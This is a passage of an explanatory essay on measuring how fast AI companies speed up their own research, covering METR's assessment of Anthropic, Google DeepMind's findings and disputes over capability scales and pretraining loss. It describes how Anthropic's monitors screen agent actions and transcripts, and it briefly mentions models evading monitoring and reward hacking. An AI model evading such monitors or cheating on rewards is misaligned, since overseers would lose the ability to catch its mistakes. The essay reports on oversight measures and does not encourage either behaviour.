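Outsiders can look for an acceleration in other public data, such as revenue, but these can mislead too. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold. If one company starts with $90 of revenue and grows 3.5-fold a year, while another starts with $10 and grows tenfold, their total grows 4.2-fold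 in the first year and 5.1-fold in the second. The total speeds up even though neither company does, because the faster-growing company makes up more of it each year.

In the spring of 2026, METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its first Frontier Risk Report. Testing internal models gives a more current measure of capability than testing public ones, but to learn about speed, METR needed to see how a company had produced its models and how long that had taken.

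### Which records to keep

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics for tracking how far AI has automated AI research and what the consequences are. The metrics are meant to fill the gaps that benchmarks leave. A few are familiar, such as capability evaluations, trials and staff surveys. A company could collect most of the others in the ordinary course of business.

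One useful measure is how researchers spend their time. Suppose the researchers at a company spend 16 hours of a 40-hour week writing code and 4 hours checking work done by AI. A year later, they spend 4 hours writing code and 16 hours checking. This shows that AI has taken over most of the coding and that checking might now be what slows the company down. If AI output has grown tenfold in the same year, each piece of work gets only 40% as much checking time as before. A company would need time-tracking software to collect these figures, and some researchers would probably resent it.

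Another metric is how the company divides its computing power among uses such as training, experiments, serving customers and running AI researchers. If a company raises the share that runs AI researchers from 2% to 10%, it can run five times as many of them without buying more chips or improving its model. Chan and colleagues consider this one of the easier metrics for companies to track, and think outsiders could roughly estimate it from public sources.

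A third metric, the capital share, is the fraction of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing power, rather than to people. A company that spends $6 billion a year on computing power for research and $2 billion on researchers has a capital share of 75%. If it later spends $18 billion on computing power and the same $2 billion on researchers, the share rises to 90%. You would expect such a rise if AI were replacing people, but it would also happen if chips became more expensive or the company decided to train a larger model. Looking at how the company divides its computing power would help distinguish these cases, which is why Chan and colleagues recommend using the metrics together.

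Chan and colleagues also want companies to measure the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. Faster research can increase the need for oversight by producing more work to check and raising the stakes of each decision. It can also weaken oversight, because researchers who no longer write the code themselves may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes. But AI could also narrow the gap, since agents leave detailed logs that other AI systems can read around the clock. Chan and colleagues would worry, for example, if a company let AI make more high-stakes decisions while people were finding more defects in its work.

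Companies have commercial reasons to keep some of these figures secret, so Chan and colleagues suggest that a company could share them confidentially with auditors or governments, which could then publish industry-wide totals. Totals would protect secrets, but they could also hide a takeoff that had begun at only one company.

### Anthropic's three measures

In September 2026, Anthropic published three measures of its own that cover many of the same things. The main one, the R&D Automation Index, uses a scale adapted from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part in a piece of work, to AL5, where AI does it fully autonomously. At AL3, AI collaborates with people, and at AL4 it "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises.

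Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, according to Mint's *Anthropic Reveals How Claude Leads 26% Of Its R&D Work*. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. Anthropic found no area in which Claude was fully autonomous.

This is a very fast change, but the index measures who does the work, not how quickly the company progresses. If Claude did its 26% instantly, without supervision, and gave no help with anything else, the company would finish the same work in 74% of the time, a speedup of about 1.35 times. The real effect could be larger, because Claude also collaborates on most of the other work, or smaller, because people still supervise it and the tasks it leads may be the easy ones.

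Forecasters are already extending the trend. Benjamin Todd, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, expects Claude to lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and thinks nearly full automation is plausible by the end of that year. A straight line through the February and August figures would reach 100% in early 2028, though automation rarely proceeds that steadily, and the last few per cent of the work could be the hardest to automate.

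The second measure concerns the oversight of agents. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at once on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. One monitor checks every action before the agent can carry it out, and another reviews the agents' transcripts afterwards. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by research and engineering agents that month and found that the first monitor had blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in total. The second flagged one or two transcripts in every thousand, and the company passed about 50 high-priority cases a week to human reviewers.

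People examined roughly one high-priority case for every four or five million decisions. That could be adequate if the agents rarely do anything wrong and the monitors catch it when they do, but it would be alarming if the monitors miss a lot. We can't tell which is true from the published numbers, because they include only what the monitors caught.

Anthropic's last measure is the share of computing power that goes to safety. In one week of July, safety work used about 6% of the computing power for all AI research and about 12% of the computing power for AI-driven research. Anthropic calls these estimates conservative and notes that some safety research depends more on people than on computing power. Safety research is more likely to keep pace with an acceleration if its share holds steady, but one week's data can't show whether the share is rising or falling.

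Anthropic wants other companies to publish similar figures. It concedes that no standard method exists for producing them, and that using AI to judge how much of the work AI did has its own risks.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

All three measures come from the company they describe, but METR's assessment let outsiders look at the records. Anthropic began arranging the assessment earlier in 2026, and METR's staff worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it access to their models, as the Associated Press explains in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

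METR did not expect to find a clear acceleration. It reasoned that improvements get harder to find and that progress depends heavily on computing power, so a company could speed up only with a remarkable increase in something else.

The evidence covered most of what a researcher might ask for:

- benchmark scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks and answers
- the history of Anthropic's algorithmic efficiency, and how well it used its chips and data
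- the computing power that went into each part of training
- headcount, and which employees had produced which gains
- surveys of staff, counts of code, and spending on running agents
- internal documents about research that AI had done by itself
- about 15 interviews with important staff

The assessment was limited because the interviews left out particularly sensitive subjects and Anthropic refused a small number of requests for data. METR also depended heavily on two Anthropic employees, whom it considered the best informed people at the company on measuring acceleration. They collected data, did analysis and commented on METR's work. Their help made the assessment possible in eleven weeks, but it also meant that METR often relied on their view of the company.

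The main public result comes from the AECI, Anthropic's version of the index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The company made as much progress on the index in one year as in the previous two. Rodriguez writes in *AI is now building AI twice as fast* that METR repeated the calculation with other statistical methods, with other sets of benchmarks and with some models left out, and that almost every version gave a figure of about two.

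METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised if the true speedup were as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times. This range is wider than the confidence interval because it also allows for doubts about whether the index measures the right thing. METR's staff disagreed, and the estimate reflects what most of those on the project believed.

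### Why METR credits AI with most of the speedup

METR was confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's computing power was already growing every year before October 2025, so it could explain an acceleration only if it had started to grow faster. METR found that it had not.

Other changes could have started the acceleration, such as a burst of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but Rodriguez recounts that they could not explain why the faster pace had lasted. METR's best guess was that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026.

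The faster pace seems to begin in October 2025, which is consistent with AI causing it, because that is when Claude became good enough to write code alone for hours at a time. One researcher told METR that the company was finding promising directions because people could give Claude ten ideas and see which worked. Most of the benefit came from this kind of assistance. METR understood that AI could not yet contribute very significantly on its own to the most important parts of training, although researchers reported early signs that it soon might.

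This is reasonable evidence that AI helped, but weak support for a number as precise as 80%. METR reached that number by ruling out other explanations, so missing one would make the figure too high. METR describes the figure as very uncertain.

Informal polls on Anthropic's Slack add little certainty. Staff who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Under Redwood Research's interpretation, a literal figure of 12 means that Anthropic would be just as happy to lose all its AI assistance if each technical employee could do 12 hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Few respondents can have meant that. The doubling might still reflect a real improvement in the models, but it could also reflect growing enthusiasm or a change in what people used them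 for.

### Reasons the estimate may be too low or too high

METR gives three reasons why it could have underestimated the acceleration, in a text reproduced in German in *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* (uncutnews.ch). Some of Anthropic's growth rates had recently risen further, AI might take over more research tasks and speed progress up again, and the AECI had sometimes risen more slowly than the models' real-world effects. In mathematics, for example, models' test scores have not risen much faster than before, even though AI now solves problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

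The estimate of the acceleration could be too high, either because it gives too little weight to causes other than AI or because Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. The AECI also consists mainly of tasks whose answers are easy to check, so METR is less sure that broader, vaguer work has improved at the same pace. A different scale of difficulty could also change the result.

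The philosopher Toby Ord gives the most specific objection. He finds that if Mythos was a single jump, as its much larger training run would suggest, the scores show progress only about 1.4 times as fast. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replies that the scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic let it publish. This is a fair reply, but everyone else would have to trust evidence they can't see.

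Anthropic's acceleration also looks smaller when one compares its models with other companies' models instead of its own earlier ones. METR thinks Anthropic may have been catching up, or its rivals may have tuned their models more closely to the tests. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. The evidence makes some acceleration at Anthropic very likely, but it doesn't settle whether the figure is 1.4 or 2.

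### What Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including its analysis of possible bottlenecks. The agreement let METR publish its overall conclusions freely and state whether they depended on redacted material. METR's conclusions did depend on redacted material, and it published a table describing, as far as it could, the kinds of evidence it was unable to share.

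Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish says the details were redacted because they are commercially sensitive and because an account of exactly what is driving the speedup "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would make the dangers worse.

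METR says the public now has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal for such an important question. Much of the evidence hidden from the public also had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit it together, so other experts might well have read it differently.

McCandlish's argument is convincing for technical methods but weaker for rates of progress, because a competitor who learns that Anthropic's rate has doubled does not learn how to double its own. Confidential reporting to a government would avoid most of the problem. Mowshowitz supports a more forceful version, in which the US Congress would subpoena the full report.

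The same assessment shows why the detail matters. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, which also read the private version, concluded that the public report understated the acceleration overall. Rodriguez reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. The public wording was accurate, but few readers would have guessed that the figure was so close to two. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its stock market listing that it has crossed its own threshold for the pace of AI research.

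The rules for outside evaluators were changing while METR worked. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. But people who spoke to Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* said that both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication in early October. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions. Reuters also saw a contract that barred evaluators from publishing confidential information without a company's consent.

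Days later Anthropic announced better terms for a separate project. Six METR employees now have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They still can't see the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings and can demand only narrowly defined redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing what was removed. These terms could make future estimates easier to trust, but newer evaluators still need Anthropic's approval to publish.

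### Google DeepMind found no significant speedup

A month before METR reported, Google DeepMind looked for the same effect in its own records and found little. According to Mowshowitz's *Gemini 4 Argon*, the company's safety report on that model includes, for the first time, a broad assessment of how far AI has automated research inside the company.

The Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) reports that AI wrote more than 75% of Google DeepMind's production code. The share of proposed code changes that people handed over entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September, but about 88% still needed work from a person. Twelve senior leaders and specialists answered a survey, and the company concluded that AI had not significantly sped up its research from start to finish. It rated the risk from such a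 speedup as low for now. People were still essential for choosing directions, designing experiments and working out why a training run had gone wrong.

Google DeepMind also has an index that combines 92 tests. It had risen by 0.118 points a month since April 2026, compared with 0.091 before. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and computing power rather than help from AI.

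| | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|
| Recent growth of the company's index, compared with earlier growth | 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (interval 1.5 to 2.8) | 1.3 times as fast since April 2026, not statistically significant |
| Work that AI does mostly by itself | 26% of AI research work in August | 11.9% of code changes in September |
| People who gave their views | About 15 in METR's interviews, and more in internal surveys | 12 in a survey |
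| Role of computing power | Not the cause of the acceleration, in METR's judgement | With investment, the reason Argon scored above the trend |

The two companies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. "Not statistically significant" means that chance alone could easily produce a difference of this size in about half a year of data, so the pace may still have changed. An increase of 1.3 times is also the lower figure that would not have surprised METR at Anthropic. However, the indexes contain different tests, so 1.9 and 1.3 are not directly comparable.

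The real disagreement could also arise simply because Anthropic uses AI more heavily in its research. If so, measuring the pace at one company is little help in estimating it at another. Google's figures are also a reason for caution about code counts, because a company can have AI write three quarters of its code without a measurable change in how fast its models improve. Anthropic itself says that its eightfold rise in code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

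Google's leaders have been less cautious than its report. The week the report came out, co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini was already helping to build its successor, and that the company would be a couple of models further on by the time people saw the recording. At the end of November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, who has led Google DeepMind since August, told the Financial Times that advances in recursive self-improvement had contributed to faster development and better models. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* summarises the interview. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) adds that Google intends to keep people in charge of the process because of concerns about losing control.

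Both the report and Kavukcuoglu could be right. The report's figures stop in September, and Google has since released more models. But Kavukcuoglu gave no numbers, and was speaking for a company that wants to look competitive with OpenAI and Anthropic. A safety report has the opposite bias, since a company would rather not announce that its research is accelerating out of control. Without an outside assessment like METR's, it is hard to know how much either bias matters.

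### The strength of the loop

METR's findings allow a rough estimate of the progress multiplier, which is the rate of AI progress with AI assistance divided by the rate without it. If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, Anthropic without AI would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace, so the multiplier is 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7. If the new pace were 1.3 times the old one, the multiplier would be about 1.2, and if it were 3 times the old one, the multiplier would be about 2.1. These figures assume that AI gave no help before October 2025. If it did, the multiplier is higher.

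This is closer to takeoff speed than any benchmark result, but it is still one value at one time. The strength of the feedback loop is how much the multiplier rises when the models improve. If the next year's gain in capability raised the multiplier from 1.7 to 1.8, Anthropic would continue at roughly its present pace. If the same gain raised it to 3.4, progress would about double again. METR's assessment is compatible with either outcome. METR saw no bottleneck that seemed likely to stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as new information arrived, and it had little confidence in its final view.

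METR could in principle repeat the assessment every few months and track how the multiplier changes. But each time it would have to separate AI's contribution from everything else, and the errors in doing so are now about as large as the changes it would be trying to detect.

The other approach is to calculate the returns to research from the company's records, by dividing the number of times algorithmic efficiency doubled by the number of times research effort doubled. METR saw data on efficiency, headcount and spending on agents, which is most of what the calculation requires. But research effort includes the agents' work, and nobody knows how many hours of an agent's time equal an hour of a researcher's. Suppose efficiency rises eightfold in a year, which is three doublings. If you give the agents little weight, total effort might have grown fourfold, or two doublings, and the returns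 would be 1.5, which supports a forecast of an explosion. If you give them more weight, effort in the same records might have grown 16-fold, or four doublings, and the returns would be 0.75, which supports a forecast of a slowdown.

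## Whether any scale of capability can show acceleration

METR's estimate that Anthropic's models have been improving 1.9 times as fast as before holds only if a point on the company's index represented the same amount of improvement in 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic may hardly have sped up if the later points represent smaller improvements, and it has sped up by a factor of more than 1.9 if they represent larger ones. Anyone who reports an acceleration has to make an assumption like this, and some researchers think nobody can justify it.

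### Order and distance

The finishing positions in a race show who beat whom, but not whether the winner was ahead by a second or a minute. They form an ordinal scale, which gives only the order. The runners' times also show the gaps, because a second is the same amount of time anywhere in the race. Times form an interval scale, on which equal differences stand for equal amounts.

You need an interval scale to see acceleration, because you have to compare the size of this year's gain with the size of last year's. Many scales can rank the same models in the same order and still disagree about the gaps. Suppose a company's best model has a time horizon of one hour, and the horizon doubles every year. METR's curve, with the same steepness of 0.6 as in the earlier example, also gives each model's chance of success on a one-hour task:

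| Year | Time horizon | Doublings since the start | Success on one-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 hour | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 2 hours | 1 | 65% |
| 3 | 4 hours | 2 | 77% |
| 4 | 8 hours | 3 | 86% |
| 5 | 16 hours | 4 | 92% |

Measured in hours, progress accelerates, with gains of 1, 2, 4 and 8 hours. It is steady when measured in doublings and slows when measured in success rates, where the gains shrink from 15 percentage points to 6. All three columns are correct and rank the five models in the same order.

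A suitable scale can make any unbroken record of improvement look steady. For example, a scale could label each level of ability with the date on which a model first reached it. On this scale, AI would improve by exactly one year every year, even during an intelligence explosion. The scale would be useless for measuring takeoff, but it would rank levels of ability as well as any benchmark does.

The newsletter Understanding AI gives a real example of a test making progress appear to slow. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam from 2020, GPT-3 scored 43.9%, GPT-4 had reached 86.4% by 2023, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so it is almost impossible to score much above 93%, and this ceiling explains why progress seemed to stall. A test can also stretch or compress progress in the middle of its range, where the distortion is harder to notice because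 scores are not near a ceiling.

### Lewis's case against every vertical axis

Gregory Lewis, then a contractor for Forethought, argued in August 2026 that there is no good vertical axis for plotting AI capability. He accepts that the usual measures rank models roughly correctly, but he objects to drawing any conclusions from the distances between their scores. A pupil who gets 60% in a maths exam is probably better at maths than one who gets 40%, but few people would conclude that she is 50% better. That conclusion would require marks to be proportional to skill at exam questions, and skill at exam questions to be proportional to skill at maths.

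Treating time horizons as proportional to capability gives an odd result. Claude Opus 4.5 had an estimated horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. The gain of 426 minutes exceeds Opus 4.5's entire horizon, so one update would count as a greater advance than everything from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Lewis admits that Opus 4.6 was above the trend and that its estimate was very uncertain, but the problem would arise without that model too, because every doubling adds as much as all the earlier growth put together.

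Lewis suspects that time horizons rise exponentially because the time a person needs for a task seems to grow exponentially with its difficulty, so a slightly harder problem can take several times as long. If this is right, models that improve by the same amount every year will have exponentially growing time horizons. Lewis also finds that a model's horizon doubles with roughly every six percentage points it gains on METR's whole set of tasks. The same results therefore form a steep curve when plotted as time horizons and a much straighter line when plotted as raw scores.

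The Epoch Capabilities Index avoids this explosive growth, but its intervals depend on the S-shaped curve that converts scores into ability. With this curve, a rise from 50% to 88% on a typical benchmark counts as much as a rise from 88% to 98%. Other curves can fit the scores about as well. Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem, since changing the curve would alter the details more than the overall picture.

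He worries more about the benchmarks themselves, because researchers design them to tell the current models apart. By his calculation, benchmarks released since the start of 2024 are on average about 1.5 times as sensitive to differences in ability as older ones. Suppose a model's ability exceeds a benchmark's difficulty by one unit. The model would score 73% if the benchmark had the older sensitivity and 82% if it had the newer one. Someone who assumed the older sensitivity in both cases would take the 82% to mean a gap of 1.5 units, and would mistake steady progress for a 50% acceleration.

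Epoch's method avoids this simple mistake by estimating how sensitive each benchmark is. But it can distinguish faster progress from more sensitive tests only by assuming that scores on every benchmark follow a curve of the same shape. Lewis points out that real benchmarks fit this assumption only approximately.

### Hours as a real unit

The best defence of time horizons is that an hour is a meaningful unit outside the test. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so an AI system that can do tasks twice as long might be about twice as useful, and Lewis grants that this argument is reasonable. The trend in hours also bears directly on when AI will be able to do a week-long programming task, so someone asking that question can ignore the dispute about capability in general.

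However, METR's hours depend on whose time is measured. On tasks that came from maintaining METR's code, METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the outsiders it had hired. A factor of ten is more than three doublings, or about a year of progress at the current pace. This difference would distort the slope if familiarity saves more time on long tasks than on short ones.

The unit also becomes less clear as tasks get longer. METR notes that all its tasks are self-contained, while most projects that take people months require them to work together. METR's tests could not show whether a model with a three-year horizon could replace someone who gets regular feedback from a manager or someone who works completely alone.

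An AI system that could do every task people can do, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. METR accepts that this is a good argument for expecting horizons to grow faster than exponentially at some point. But this would happen even if the underlying ability were rising steadily. A shorter doubling time could therefore mean either that AI research has sped up or that models are nearing the end of the scale.

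Existing data do not determine the future shape of the curve. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable models to the results from METR's enlarged task set. The models fit about equally well and give similar estimates for the past, but their forecasts differ greatly. The plain exponential model gives a doubling time of about 4.3 months, with a 95% range from 3.7 to 5.1.

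Even estimates of recent progress depend on how the data are analyzed. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a mistake in regularization, a technique that stops a fitted curve from taking extreme values. Correcting it cut the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20% and those of earlier models by less. A 20% cut is only about five weeks of progress at the current pace, but it affects the slope of the trend because the newest models' estimates change most. METR warns that, as models run out of tasks they cannot do, its results are becoming more sensitive to such modelling choices.

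Lewis also found that changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowered its estimated time horizon by about a quarter. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length. In this case, time horizons don't even rank models correctly, because a model with strictly better results gets a lower score.

### When several measures agree

A more general reply is that any one scale may be distorted, but different scales are unlikely to be distorted in the same way at once. As described earlier, Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of its four measures. This would be strong evidence of acceleration if the measures were independent.

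Lewis argues that they may share a flaw. About a quarter of METR's tasks are single small steps, such as choosing the right file, and most of the rest are jobs that require many steps. Small gains in accuracy per step raise the success rate much more on these longer jobs. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a ten-step job about 60% of the time, if one mistake ruins it. Raising its accuracy to 98% adds only three percentage points on single steps but about 22 on the ten-step job.

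The leading models finished most of the small steps and moved on to the longer jobs around the time companies introduced reasoning models. New benchmarks in maths, coding and long chains of reasoning also entered the Epoch index around then. Both scales might therefore have become more sensitive to what the new models were good at, in which case both would show acceleration even if progress were steady.

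This explanation fits the result for WeirdML, the one measure that showed no acceleration, because WeirdML is a single benchmark and less sensitive than the newer ones. But this support is weak because WeirdML has a short record, and Lewis describes the evidence for his explanation as far from conclusive. It is also possible that the models became much better at reasoning and the tests measured the improvement correctly.

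The measures that do show acceleration differ on its size. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that progress accelerated by 90% on its index in April 2024 and by 40% on METR's time horizons in October 2024. Together, these estimates support the conclusion that progress got faster, but they don't provide a number that a forecaster could safely use in a model of takeoff.

### Comparing a company with its own past

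A scale can be good enough to measure one company's acceleration without being a good scale of capability in general. A ruler with centimetres printed slightly too short will give the wrong height for a child, but it will still show whether she grew more this year than last, as long as the marks she has grown past are evenly spaced. Similarly, Anthropic can measure its acceleration without knowing how much capability a point on its index represents, as long as that amount has not changed much since 2024.

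METR's estimate of 1.9 is uncertain because it depends on assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that when METR repeated the calculation with other assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and that METR judged that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

The assumption matters because the models' results don't fully determine how far apart to place the tasks. A model that solves the hardest tasks has made a large advance if they lie far above the others, but a small one if they lie just above.

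The low end of the range, 1.1, would be correct if a point gained since October 2025 were worth on average only about 58% as much as an earlier point. The high end, 2.9, would be correct if a recent point were worth about one and a half times as much as an earlier one. Neither possibility seems absurd, since few benchmarks contain many tasks at the very top of the scale.

According to Brinsa, METR's published interval of 1.5 to 2.8 covers errors in the individual models' scores, but not the uncertainty from choosing which models to include in the fit. METR's broader range of 1.3 to 3 is a better guide to how much is unknown.

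Every estimate in the wider range is still above 1, so there is still evidence for some acceleration after the change of scale. But the estimated size of the acceleration depends on the scale. Anthropic's own threshold is a doubling of the pace, and among scales that fit the data about equally well, some put the company above that threshold and others below it.

Researchers can check for an uneven scale by comparing companies as they pass through the same part of it. If the points between two levels are unusually easy to gain, every company should seem to speed up when its models reach that part, whatever the date. If only Anthropic speeds up there, the cause is probably at Anthropic. The scale only has to rank models reliably, because a company that takes six months to get from one fixed level to another is faster over that stretch than a company that takes twelve, however the points are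 spaced. The test works best on companies that reach the levels at about the same time, since a later company may have learned from an earlier one.

### Pretraining loss as a shared measure

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a measure that doesn't require anyone to choose tasks. AI companies first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous amount of text. This stage is pretraining. To test the model, they give it text that they kept out of its training and record the probability it assigned to each token that actually came next. The result is its loss:

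loss = average of −ln(probability assigned to the correct token)

A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would have a loss of 0.69. Perplexity expresses the same result as a number of choices:

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. "Log-perplexity", the term Pachocki uses for his figures, is another name for the loss. Lower perplexity and lower loss both mean better predictions.

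OpenAI measured its models mainly on its internal code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki says a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the loss uses natural logarithms, as is usual, that model's perplexity was about 2.1, compared with 2.7 for GPT-3.5. He expects more transformative abilities at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70, and wants companies to agree on limits they will not cross until they can monitor such models well enough.

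Pachocki argues that measuring how well a model predicts text will stay useful longer than benchmarks. By the time of GPT-4, models had largely saturated the tests researchers had used to compare GPT-2 and GPT-3, but a model can always be scored on text prediction. The company's chart also shows a sharp acceleration in 2026. Pachocki attributes it mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power and less to automation, although AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the newest models.

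The timing on the loss scale is very different from that on other scales. Mowshowitz notes that there was little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Epoch's index and METR's time horizons both sped up during that period. On the loss scale, OpenAI made most of its progress after GPT-5.2.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained the difference in a reply on 4 December. Companies train models further after pretraining, especially with reinforcement learning, and this can greatly increase their ability without reducing their loss at all. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives Kaplan's comparison of loss with scores on the AECI, Anthropic's index:

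| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely moved. GPT-4.5 had the lowest loss of the four models but scored below o1 and o3, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140.

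Loss and the AECI rank the models differently, which is more damaging than a dispute about the size of each step. Pachocki had already conceded that loss does not include gains from reasoning. His measure may still be useful for the part of AI development it covers, particularly if he is right that AI could soon produce a burst of discoveries about pretraining. But a takeoff driven by reinforcement learning might not show up in it at all.

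Kaplan also warned that companies would game a limit on loss, and that such a limit might push them to rely more on reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach models to cheat. He would combine several measures, including capability indexes, direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and records of how much AI speeds up research.

Loss does have exact units, but companies can't yet easily compare their figures because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose one model splits a passage into 25 tokens with an average loss of 0.9, and another splits it into 20 tokens with an average loss of 1.125. Both have a total loss of 22.5, so they predict the passage equally well, although the second appears worse. Microsoft could compare its loss with OpenAI's because it uses OpenAI's tokens and obtained access to the same test text. Its MAI-2 Base model had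 a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. For other companies, Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, suggested dividing the total loss by the text's length in bytes instead of by the number of tokens.

Even comparisons among OpenAI's own models may be unreliable. Mowshowitz reports a concern that the chart may not correct for a change, introduced with GPT-4o, in how the company's models divide text into tokens. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI tested its models on only a small amount of text.

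Loss also has a version of Lewis's problem. No model can predict text perfectly, so loss has a floor, and nobody knows where it is. The important quantity may be how much avoidable loss remains above that floor. A fall from 0.99 to 0.91 and a later fall from 0.84 to 0.76 are both drops of 0.08. If the floor is 0.3, the first removes about 12% of the remaining avoidable loss and the second about 15%, which are similar steps. If the floor is 0.6, they remove about 21% and 33%. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in intelligence, so he does not treat loss as an interval scale of capability either.

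### Showing an acceleration on several scales

Lewis would mostly give up on measuring general capability and instead measure narrower things, each in its own units. For cyberattack risk, for example, one could count incidents or look at the price of insurance. Of the broad measures, he thinks economic ones are the least bad, because they record something people care about. But they can lag behind capability. Coding agents changed the way many programmers work some time after models became capable enough. A company's revenue also depends on prices and competition as well as on its models.

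Another option is to count discoveries. METR researchers Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush have examined public records of discoveries in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms for signs that language models have increased the rate of discovery. A count has clear units, but ten minor results are less important than ten famous theorems, so someone still has to decide how to weight them.

The measured speed of AI progress depends on the scale, so a claim that the speed has doubled is incomplete unless it names the scale. A company that reports an acceleration should show it on several measures with different weaknesses, and repeat the calculation with other reasonable assumptions about difficulty. For a company such as Anthropic, these measures could include time horizons, a capability index, pretraining loss and the time its researchers need to reach a fixed result. Disagreement between the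 measures can be informative. For example, a rising index with a flat pretraining loss suggests that the gains are coming from training after pretraining.

A very large acceleration would probably still appear under most of these changes of scale. If an index showed progress at ten times the old pace, and the value of a point were subject to errors as large as those in METR's reanalysis, the true pace would be between about 6 and 15 times the old one. With the same errors, an apparent doubling could be anything from 1.2 to 3 times the old pace, so the errors matter most early in a takeoff, when a warning would be most useful.

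## Whether faster researchers mean faster progress

In informal polls in 2026, staff at Anthropic said on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive, while METR judged that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The first number is probably far too high, but even if it were correct, it would be compatible with the second, because speeding up a task speeds up a researcher's work as a whole by less, the company's research by less still, and the improvement of its models by even less. Researchers disagree about how much the speed-up shrinks at these stages, mainly because they disagree about whether more thinking can make up for a shortage of computing power.

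### How a tenfold speed-up becomes a small one

Suppose a researcher spends 60% of the week on tasks that AI makes ten times as fast, and AI gives no help with the other 40%. Work that used to take 100 hours now takes 40 + 6 = 46, so the researcher is about 2.2 times as fast:

1 ÷ (0.4 + 0.6 ÷ 10) = 2.2

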